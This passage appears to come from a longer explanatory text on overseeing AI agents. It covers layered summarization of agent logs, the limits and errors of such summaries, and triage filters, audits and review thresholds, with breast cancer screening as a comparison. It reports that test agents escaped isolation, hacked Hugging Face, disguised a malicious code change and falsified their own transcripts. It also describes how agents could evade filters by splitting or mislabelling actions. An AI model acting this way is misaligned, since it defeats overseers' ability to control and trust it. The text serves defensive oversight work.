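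An agent's record is often too long for a model to summarize well in one pass, so the software cuts it into pieces and has a model summarize each one. It then groups those summaries, has a model summarize each group, and repeats this until one page is left. The agent in the earlier worked example writes 3.24 million words a day. Reducing that to 500 words means compressing it about 6,500 to 1, which takes four rounds of summarizing if each round shortens its input to a ninth.

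| Text | Words | Reading time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 3,240,000 | 38 six-hour days |
| First layer | 360,000 | 4 six-hour days |
| Second layer | 40,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Third layer | 4,400 | 19 minutes |
| Page for the person | 490 | 2 minutes |

A 20-word sentence on the final page summarizes about 130,000 words of records, or nine hours of reading. If the software keeps the intermediate summaries, a reader who doubts the sentence can first check the 180-word summary it was drawn from.

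Recursive summarization predates coding agents. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it on whole books, partly to see how people could supervise a task too long for them to check directly. A person who had not read the book could still compare the summary of one passage with that passage. The summaries matched the average quality of human-written ones for only about 5 percent of books, but models have improved greatly since then.

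Anthropic adapted the idea after October 2024, when it released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a system that summarizes individual interactions, then summarizes those summaries into an overview of how someone is using the model. The overview can expose misuse that no single interaction would reveal. A click farm, for example, uses software to click on advertisements and simulate public interest. Each click looks harmless, but a page summarizing ten thousand interactions makes the pattern obvious. Layered summaries therefore help with a problem that hiring more reviewers does not solve. Sumers and colleagues call their system early research with room to improve.

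Each layer can also lose facts. If each layer keeps a particular fact with probability 0.95, the fact reaches the final page after four layers 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). If a decision depends on three such facts, all three reach the page only 54 percent of the time. With a probability of 0.99 per layer, these figures rise to 96 and 89 percent.

The calculation assumes that every layer has the same chance of losing the fact, independently of the others. In practice, a fact that appears in fifty places has fifty chances to get through the first layer, while a single harmful command has one. The 0.95 probability also requires the model to recognize at every layer that the fact is important. Each layer drops eight words in nine, so a detail that looks ordinary has perhaps one chance in nine of getting through each layer and about one in 6,500 of reaching the page.

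### The information limit

Let X be what the agent did, Y the record of it and Z a summary. If the model that writes the summary has only the record to work from, a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. However capable the model is, its summary cannot contain more information about the agent's actions than the record does. If a log records the name of a file the agent sent but not its contents, no summary of that log can establish what was in the file. The inequality also holds at every layer, so later layers cannot recover what the first one dropped.

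A summary may still be more useful than the record. Someone with two minutes learns more from a 500-word summary than from the first 500 words of a log. The summary may also identify a web address in the log as belonging to a file-sharing service, a detail the reader would have overlooked. The inequality applies to a reader with unlimited time and all the model's background knowledge.

A summary is enough for a particular decision if the overseer would decide the same way after reading the whole record. If two records that call for different decisions could lead to the same summary, the overseer needs more detail. Suppose one agent repairs a program until its tests pass, and another deletes the failing test. "All tests pass" is true in both cases, so the overseer can't tell from it whether to merge the change. Adding "the agent changed no tests" to the first summary would distinguish the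 two.

Somebody therefore has to know the question before the model writes the summary. The answer to a known question can be very short. One bit is enough to answer "Did the agent send any file outside the company?", but it doesn't help with an unrelated question. At about one bit per letter, a 500-word page holds around 2,500 bits, so it can answer at most about 2,500 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and ordinary prose answers far fewer. A page can easily answer the twenty or thirty questions that an organization has thought of, but the most worrying action may be one that nobody thought to ask about. If the organization keeps the full record, it can still ask about that action later.

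### Errors in summaries of articles and books

These limits apply even to a perfect summarizer, and real models also make mistakes. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported. A typical overgeneralization changes "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization that summaries written by people had. Asking the models for accuracy made them overgeneralize more, and newer models tended to perform worse than older ones.

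All ten models are now out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The type of error is more informative, because the summaries dropped the words that limited the claim. An agent's log has many such words. The first layer could shorten "the tests passed on the small example" to "the tests passed", and later layers would have no sign that anything was missing.

Omissions are harder to study than false statements, because the researcher must know the whole source. For *FABLES*, Yekyung Kim and colleagues (2024) therefore hired people who had already read the books being summarized. These readers judged 3,158 claims in model-written summaries of 26 recently published books. About 90 percent of the best model's claims were faithful to the book. The readers also found that summaries left out important events and gave too much space to the end of the story. Someone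 who had not read the book could have caught a false claim by looking up the scene, but would not have known to look for a missing event.

Agent logs are harder to summarize than articles or novels because they aren't written for readers, most of their content is unimportant, and the agent may have reasons to hide something. After an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to rely on summaries of such logs.

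### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models, one of them an unreleased research model, in an environment that was supposed to isolate agents from the internet and from one another. Some agents escaped, communicated through a shared software server and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

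| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test in which agents are using such a board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the shared server unavailable. OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of it and takes it offline |
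| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |

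OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack had ended. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and removed the attackers. Early on 12 July, most of the agents had also stopped running, and the outside investigators could not determine why.

People at OpenAI had seen agents communicating weeks earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed or why the communication mattered. OpenAI does not explain how information passed from the responders to the leaders, so outsiders cannot tell whether a short report left the message board out. It would have been easy to omit. Responders checking for an intruder would have their answer once they found that a company test caused the alert, and the message board would seem like a mere curiosity unless someone asked whether the agents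 could be working together. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was based on a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, but the company still could not tell which model had powered them. That information was in OpenAI's records.

OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main board by the end of 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

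No human reader could have kept up with the board. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, which would have taken nearly 20 hours to read at one minute each. Over the whole period, the board averaged almost ten new items a minute, enough to occupy ten people around the clock. At a minute each, one person would need about 194 six-hour days to read all 70,000 items. One minute may be too little, since many messages were strings of abbreviations that made no sense without their context, and about 6,000 items were whole files.

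### How three investigators read the record

Besides the message board, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many were many millions of tokens long. Even if the average were only one million, the transcripts would contain about 975 million words, and one person reading six hours a day would need more than 11,000 days to finish them. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. At six hours a day, they could have read about 6,500 messages, or 9 percent of the board, if they had opened no transcripts.

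They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, in a process with layers much like those described above:

1. The investigators chose a behavior to look for, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts.
2. The model went through every transcript in stretches short enough for it to process at once. For each stretch it listed the entries that showed the behavior, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
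3. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, sometimes went back to the transcripts, and wrote a document with conclusions and examples.
4. The investigators read documents, checked some of the quoted passages and wrote their report.

They ran twelve such searches over the full set of transcripts, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits on these and their other analyses. This produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 400 words a page, a thousand pages take nearly five reading days. The transcripts were too long for anyone to read, and the three investigators write that they also did not have time to read and use much of the output from three of the twelve searches.

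Without this help, the investigators could not have worked out when the attack began, who coordinated it or how many agents took part. They say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time. Hugging Face, which had a smaller log, reports that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It first had to find a suitable model, because the safety filters on commercial models blocked requests full of real attack commands. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the later reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. This first layer of grouping shortened the list by a factor of less than three, and a person spending a minute on each group would still have needed 17 days to read it.

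The analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol contained errors that Wijk and colleagues did not notice for some time. An agent preparing a draft chart missed a large amount of data. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators discovered the falsification only in later work, and then ran a separate search for it. That search found 96 transcripts with clear signs of falsification but missed others, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

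The result also depended on how the question was worded. A strict search found that 20 percent or more of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of cheating the test, gave around 50 percent. A summary that gave only one figure would leave out this difference.

The investigators thought that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also expected that they had missed others. Readers can't estimate how many from the report, because nobody read a random sample of transcripts in full and compared them with the model's findings.

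### Who writes the account

Most people who use agents see a different kind of summary, which the agent writes itself when it finishes. This requires nothing extra, and the agent has information about what it was trying to do. But an error that spoiled the work can also spoil the report. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group could have described its result in good faith and still been wrong.

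An agent may also describe a harmful action as harmless. During the attack, one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labeled it temporary network diagnostics. Reports can omit things, too. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six real cases of an agent thinking about warning a person about the others' behavior. None of them did, so someone relying on the agents' own reports would have learned nothing about it. Some noted that reporting was not their task, or that there was no user to tell.

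A separate model that summarizes the log can include actions the agent would have left out. But when the log contains the agent's reasoning, the agent's excuses can end up in the summary. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its account of the malicious change did not make clear that the label was deceptive. They had a second AI agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had perhaps exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. The second check made the account less accurate, probably because both reviewers had the same weakness.

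GPT-5.6 Sol had a further conflict of interest because about 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on it. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie. Using a model from another developer would reduce this risk. Giving one summarizer only the commands and their results, without the agent's reasoning, would also reduce it, but that summarizer would have less evidence of what the agent intended.

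The log itself can be false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, the agents made the record of a command or its output differ from what really happened. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool not people but an automatic grader that they mistakenly believed would read their transcripts. However, a person reading the transcript or a model summarizing it would see the same false entry. In terms of the inequality, Y is then a poor guide to X, and better summaries of Y do not help. A second record outside the agents' control can help. According to the reconstruction that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face matched the agents' logs with its own platform's logs.

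### Making a summary checkable

The simplest safeguard is to link each claim in a summary to the passage in the record that supports it, so that a reader can check, for example, whether the agent "changed no tests". This lets readers catch invented claims and claims that have lost their qualifications. Links work poorly when the passage is hard to understand alone, which was a constant problem for Wijk and colleagues, and they do not show what the summary left out.

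Links are also useful only to people who can follow them. The private version of the investigators' report contained over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, objects that OpenAI also defined the period under investigation and supplied the data. These are serious limits on outside scrutiny, though the investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

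To find what a summary omits, a reviewer has to start from the record, reading randomly chosen parts and checking whether the summary includes whatever is important there. The investigators used a version of this test to find out whether they had the right transcripts. They started with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the message board and had an AI agent look for the transcript each came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the source of only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. Using a larger sample, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

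Nothing in those transcripts would have revealed that the rest were missing. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, and the investigators repeated the test with a new sample. This time their AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and the likely author of six more. The additional transcripts changed the report considerably, showing among other things that agents had successfully falsified entries in their records.

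Some claims can be tested against known answers. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators had software estimate the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. To check the method, they hid the known times one by one and compared each with the software's estimate. In about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. This works for times and counts, but there is no comparable test for a sentence such as "the agents rarely tried to deceive people".

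Comparing two accounts of the same events can also show a reader what to check. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside investigation is 91, so a person could read both in an afternoon. They differ on how the agents got into Hugging Face accounts. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI puts the number at 14. Both may be right if the reports counted different things, but someone who read only one would have no reason to ask. Agreement between the reports would be weaker evidence, since OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation for its own.

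Checking a summary uses up some of the time it saves. Suppose a 500-word summary of one agent's day of work makes 25 claims, and it takes a minute to open and judge the passage behind each one. Reading ten random 1,000-word stretches of the record takes another 42 minutes. Including the time to read the summary, that comes to 69 minutes, compared with 38 days to read the full record. A person working six hours a day could still check only about five agents this way, and the random stretches would cover 0.3 percent of what each agent wrote.

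## Triage: choosing what a person sees

Checking the summary of one agent's day takes over an hour, so even a diligent reviewer can cover only a few agents. Triage is the automatic sorting that decides which cases a person sees. Software examines every action, and people examine only those that look most suspicious. Banks check card payments for fraud in much the same way.

### What a filter adds

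Triage usually has four steps:

1. A filter, often an AI model, gives every action a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
2. The filter flags each action whose score is above a chosen threshold.
3. The flagged actions go to a person, who decides whether to allow them.
4. All other actions go ahead without anyone reading them.

The number of harmful actions that people catch is then

caught = harmful actions × sensitivity × hit rate

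Sensitivity is the share of harmful actions that the filter flags, and the hit rate is the share of flagged harmful actions that the person recognizes. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the filter flags, is not in the formula, but it largely determines how long the reviewers' queue is.

Suppose an organization's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and its reviewers have time to review 1,100. If the reviewers picked actions at random, they would see 0.11 harmful ones a day, or one every nine days. A filter with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent flags 90 of the harmful actions and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. The reviewers have time for all 1,090, and if they recognize 80 percent of the harmful actions they see, they catch 72 a day.

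Direct coverage is about 0.11 percent with or without the filter, but with it the reviewers catch roughly 800 times as many harmful actions. Triage can therefore raise the limit on oversight without anyone reading faster. It also makes the reviewers' task easier, because people are worse at spotting rare targets, and one in twelve flagged actions is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of all actions.

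Of the 28 harmful actions that still get through, 10 never reach a person. Reviewers see and approve the other 18, so more careful reading could stop only those 18.

Reviewers fall behind again as the number of agents grows. With ten million actions a day, 1,000 of them harmful, the same filter flags 10,900. The reviewers can check a tenth of those and catch about 73 harmful actions, or 7 percent of the harmful actions instead of 72 percent. Flagged harmful actions alone would take up 900 of the 1,100 reviews they can do in a day, so they could check everything flagged only if the false-positive rate fell to 0.002 percent, a fiftieth of what it was. With 100 million actions a day, even a filter that made no mistakes would flag 10,000 harmful ones.

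A flag also helps only if it leads to an effective response. Wang and colleagues found that something had flagged a deviation in 31 percent of the 95 failed agent runs they studied, but the response never removed the error. This sample overstates how often responses fail, because it excludes runs that a good response rescued. Still, the formula assumes that every harmful action a person recognizes is also stopped, which is realistic only if flagged actions wait for the person's decision.

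### When a new kind of harm appears

A filter's sensitivity depends on what it has to recognize. Anthropic's classifier, for example, did much better on the planted commands in the company's experiment than on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. Suppose the agents in the example begin to cause harm in a way the developers of the filter did not foresee, and the filter's sensitivity drops to 10 percent. It now flags 10 harmful actions and the usual 1,000 harmless ones. The queue is only 7 percent shorter, but the reviewers catch 8 harmful actions instead of 72.

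Reviewers who keep count would notice the drop in catches but could not tell what caused it. If the agents had become safer and took only 11 harmful actions a day, the filter would flag 10 of them at its old sensitivity, and the reviewers would again have a queue of 1,010 and 8 catches. The new kind of harm may also add to the old kinds, which would make it even harder to notice.

| What happens | Harmful actions a day | Length of queue | Caught | Missed |
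|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only familiar kinds of harm | 100 | 1,090 | 72 | 28 |
| The agents become safer | 11 | 1,010 | 8 | 3 |
| A new kind replaces the familiar ones | 100 | 1,010 | 8 | 92 |
| A new kind comes on top of the familiar ones | 200 | 1,100 | 80 | 120 |

In the last row, the reviewers have a slightly busier day than usual and catch more harmful actions than before, but the number they miss quadruples. They could not detect the increase in misses from the queue, because all the evidence of it is among the actions that the filter let through.

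### Checking what the filter let through

Checking unflagged actions at random can reveal harm that the filter misses, but it is slow. When the new kind of harm has replaced the old ones, 90 harmful actions a day pass the filter, along with about 999,000 others. By the formula for comprehension audits, reviewers would need to check about 33,000 of these at random to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful action. That would take a month if they stopped reviewing flagged actions entirely, or ten months if they spent a tenth of their time on random checks.

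Even then, finding one harmful action shows only that the filter misses some. To estimate how many it misses to within about 20 percent, the reviewers would need to find around 100, which would take more than a million checks, or nearly three years. The calculation also assumes that they recognize every harmful action they read. If they recognized only 80 percent, all of these times would be a quarter longer.

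Checks that find nothing are also easy to misread. By the rule of three, if n random checks find no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, because a rate of 3/n would produce n clean checks in a row only about 5 percent of the time. A full day of 1,100 clean checks therefore puts the rate below about 0.27 percent, which could still mean up to about 2,700 harmful actions a day among the unflagged ones. Showing that fewer than 10 a day get through would take about 300,000 clean checks.

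Random audits work much better when misses are common. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes a hypothetical conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submitted papers and human experts accept 120 of those. At least 150 of the other 800 papers are also good enough to accept, so if the experts check 192 of the 800 at random, they can expect to find at least 36. Almost a fifth of the papers the AI reviewers passed over were misses, compared with one in 11,000 of the unflagged actions in the example.

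An organization can get closer to the conference's situation if it knows where harm is likely to occur. If all 90 missed actions were among the tenth of actions that send data outside the company, reviewers who sampled only from that tenth would need about 3,300 checks, or three days. But if the missed actions were all elsewhere, those reviewers would find none of them, however many checks they made.

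*Multi-Agent Screening* estimates that 150 good papers were missed, without anyone reading them, by comparing the choices of three AI reviewers. Among the papers that reviewer C did not nominate, the experts accepted 30 nominated only by reviewer A, 30 nominated only by reviewer B, and 6 nominated by both. If A and B make their mistakes independently, the number of good papers that both missed is about 30 × 30 / 6 = 150. If they tend to overlook the same papers, the number is higher. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second.

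The same comparison would work with two filters. If each independently flagged 90 of the 100 harmful actions, about 81 would appear on both lists, 9 on only the first and 9 on only the second, and the formula would correctly estimate that both filters had missed one. People would need to review only the flagged actions. But if both filters missed all of the new kind of harm, the counts would not change, and the estimate would still be one.

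Testing with planted cases takes far less work than random audits. The organization adds, for example, 100 actions it knows to be harmful to the day's million, in a form that can't do real damage, and counts how many the filter flags. If it flags 90, its true sensitivity to actions of that kind is probably between 82 and 95 percent. Of the planted actions, reviewers see only those 90. If they recognize 72, the filter and the reviewers together have caught 72 of the 100. Reid and colleagues recommend adding planted errors to what overseers approve, which measures only the people because the errors are added after the filter has run.

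Like any planted test, this one covers only failures that someone thought of. In the example, the filter could keep flagging 90 percent of the planted actions while missing 90 percent of the new kind. The test is more informative if the people who invent the cases do not work on the filter and have not seen the examples its developers used, though they may still not anticipate what the agents do next. Random audits do not require anyone to anticipate the failure, but they take too long to find rare harm, so neither method can rule out a small number of unfamiliar harmful actions.

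### Setting the threshold

Lowering a filter's threshold makes it flag more harmful actions, but also many more harmless ones. The table shows invented figures for one filter at three possible thresholds, when reviewers take flagged actions in the order they arrive.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged | Harmful actions reviewed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 160 | 60 | 48 |
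| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 72 |
| Low | 98% | 1% | 10,097 | 11 | 9 |

With the low threshold, the filter flags nearly all the harmful actions, but the reviewers get to only 1,100 of the 10,097 flagged actions and catch about as few harmful ones as when the filter's sensitivity was 10 percent. They could avoid this by reading from the highest score down until their time ran out, which would cover much the same actions that the medium threshold flags. With the high threshold, the reviewers have time to check 940 more actions, which they could choose at random.

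Ranking works only if the actions can wait until the list is complete. When an agent needs an answer immediately, the software has to decide about each action as it arrives. Research on learning to defer studies how software can learn from past cases which decisions to make itself and which to pass to a person. If reviewers always had time, the software could pass a case to a person whenever the expected harm prevented was worth more than the person's time. Suppose a harmful action costs $10,000, a review costs $5 and reviewers recognize 80 percent of harmful actions. A review then pays for itself if the action has more than a 1 in 1,600 chance of being harmful, since $10,000 × 0.8 / 1,600 = $5.

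If more actions pass that mark than reviewers can handle, the threshold has to rise until they can clear the queue. If it rises to a 1 percent chance of harm, the last review of the day prevents $80 of expected damage for $5 of work. The organization can use that difference to work out what another reviewer would be worth, which it cannot do from the length of the queue alone.

Recent work adds more realistic limits. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) caps the number of cases each expert gets in each period, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be too much on a given day. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) has the software learn how well each person or model does different kinds of task while keeping all of them within their long-run limits. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*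 (2026), the penalty for passing a case to the experts depends on how busy they already are. In the example, the medium threshold would keep the reviewers busy 99 percent of the time, and by the earlier queue formula about 109 actions would be waiting or under review on average. The filter could flag no more than 770 actions a day if the reviewers were to stay below the 70 percent busy time that Cummings and Guerlain suggested.

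Another assumption is that reviewers are equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets a person's accuracy vary with the work they have already done, while keeping their workload between an upper and a lower limit. Reviewers can then catch just as many harmful actions when the system flags fewer actions. If a higher threshold reduced the number of harmful actions in the queue from 90 to 75, but the shorter queue raised the reviewers' hit rate from 80 to 96 percent, they would still catch 72.

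However, when a filter that learns in this way lets a harmful action through, it never receives the correction that would teach it to flag the next one. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* deals with such a system, which receives human feedback only on the cases it passes on to a person, and only after a delay. Random checks of unflagged actions are useful even if they are too few to estimate how much the filter misses, because each harmful action they find gives the filter an example it would not otherwise have had.

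### Equal accuracy, unequal review

How much review a system needs depends on how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which its overall accuracy does not show. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this for 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. The simulated policy accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the others to a person. The reliability of the combined system is

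reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

No clinician took part in this step; Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would get 90 percent of the cases right. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, and tested it on the other half. A system passed if the test showed, with 95 percent confidence, that its reliability was at least 76 percent.

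Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8 percent of the verdicts right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5 percent. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of its verdicts, and Sonnet 5 needed a quarter less review, at 29.6 percent. Both ended up well above the target, GPT-5.4 at 82.8 percent and Sonnet 5 at 85.6 percent. By the formula, about 78 percent of GPT-5.4's unreviewed verdicts were right, and about 84 percent of Sonnet 5's.

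Triage considerably reduces how much people must review. If the software had picked Sonnet 5's cases for review at random, people would have had to review about three quarters of them to reach the same reliability. But the gap between the two systems depends on the target. A threshold can fall only between confidence levels that the system uses, so some systems had to send people far more cases than the target required. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence better predicted its mistakes, yet people had to review 61.9 percent of Qwen's cases and 33.9 percent of MiniMax's. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only if people reviewed every case. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

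The savings also nearly disappear as the target rises. At 85 percent, every system needed people to review more than 90 percent of its cases. One reason is that reviewers are assumed to be wrong one time in ten, so even reviewing every case would make the result only 90 percent reliable. Reviewers may be wrong more often than that, since the cases the software passes on are likely to be the harder ones.

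Even with the better of the two systems, about 11 of every 100 verdicts that nobody read would have been wrong. The agent would have been confident in most of these. An agent's own confidence is a reasonable score for finding honest mistakes that the agent can recognize, but it does not protect against an agent that conceals what it has done.

### Breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence that triage works comes from medicine. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported or standard screening.

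*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a commercial program called Transpara scored each image in the AI group from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of images received each score. One radiologist read the images with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on images with a score of 8 or more, and the radiologists were supposed to read the image before looking at these marks. They were also told to call a woman back for further tests if her image was among the riskiest 1 percent, unless the alarm was obviously false. In the control group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

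*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. These include interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines results from the two publications and takes its interval cancer counts from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

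| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

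The radiologists did 44.2 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. The trial counted readings, not minutes, so the time saved may be somewhat smaller if marked images take longer to read. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also cites non-randomized studies in which AI support raised detection by 17 and 18 percent.

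The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. That met the trial's goal, which was to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that low-grade early growths, the kind least likely to become dangerous, did not increase.

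The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from triage. Radiologists in the AI group did fewer second readings, but they also saw the AI's scores and marks, and the marks may account for many of the extra cancers found. Triage certainly accounts for most of the reduction in work.

The most important feature of MASAI's design for the oversight of agents is that at least one radiologist read every image. Triage removed the second reader for most women, so the AI group needed about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. In the million-action example, triage removes the only reader for 99.9 percent of actions. MASAI shows that a filter can identify cases where a second reading adds little, but it does not test what happens when nobody reads the cases it filters out.

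Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, is closer to this situation. It started with women whose mammograms had already been judged negative. An AI tool scored the images again, and the researchers offered women in the top 6.9 percent a place in the trial (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*). Those who agreed were randomly assigned to have an MRI scan or not. MRI can find cancers that mammography misses, but it is too expensive, and qualified staff are too scarce, to offer it to everyone. According to Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, the outcome the trial calls "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among the women who had the scan. The tool worked like a targeted audit of cases that had passed the first check. But the women outside the top 6.9 percent had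 no scans, so the trial does not show how many cancers the tool overlooked among them.

### Why screening is a favorable case

Developers have many examples of breast cancer, and the program used in MASAI was trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to Telegraph India. Even so, its sensitivity varied with the kind of case. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, in past screenings, the MASAI version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists found at screening but to only 45.0 percent of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first share to 93.5 percent and left the second about the same, at 44.5 percent. Some interval cancers grow so quickly that there may have been nothing to see at screening, so the lower scores are not all mistakes. Still, both versions were much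 better at flagging cancers that radiologists also found.

The conditions in Sweden were also unusually good. Kalyan Sivasailam, the founder of an Indian radiology company, told Telegraph India that the trial took place in a well-resourced program with standardized equipment and experienced radiologists, and that its results would be hard to repeat in India. A much larger trial has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

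The researchers could also count interval cancers without rereading any screening images that the radiologists had cleared, because laboratory tests on tissue samples confirm a cancer and Sweden's regional cancer registry records cancers that doctors find later. Cancer is common enough to count, at about one woman in 126 in the AI group, compared with one action in 10,000 in the example.

Some harm by agents comes to light in a similar way. For example, someone will notice that a database has been deleted. But a copied customer list or a hidden weakness in a program may never be discovered, or only when an outsider notices it, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. An organization can count on later confirmation only for harm whose victim knows about it and can trace it back.

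Finally, an agent, unlike a tumor, can change how it appears to get a lower score. An agent that pursues a forbidden goal might split a suspicious action into ten ordinary-looking ones, or describe it misleadingly, as one did in the Hugging Face attack. Agents can also easily produce outward signs of quality. Rahman and colleagues point out that an AI-written pull request can come with a polished description and its own tests and still leave reviewers unsure whether the code handles unusual cases. If reviewers or filters use such signs to decide what deserves a closer look, agents that supply them will get less scrutiny.

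This can happen without the agent intending it. If developers penalize an agent in training each time a filter flags one of its actions, the agent may learn to avoid harm, or it may learn forms of harm that the filter does not recognize. Either way, fewer actions reach the review queue. Developers can guard against this by keeping a separate filter out of training. If the number of actions flagged by the training filter falls much faster than the number flagged by the separate one, the agents have probably adapted to the training filter. This comparison cannot detect harm that neither filter recognizes, so it works best alongside planted cases of kinds that the agents have not encountered in training.

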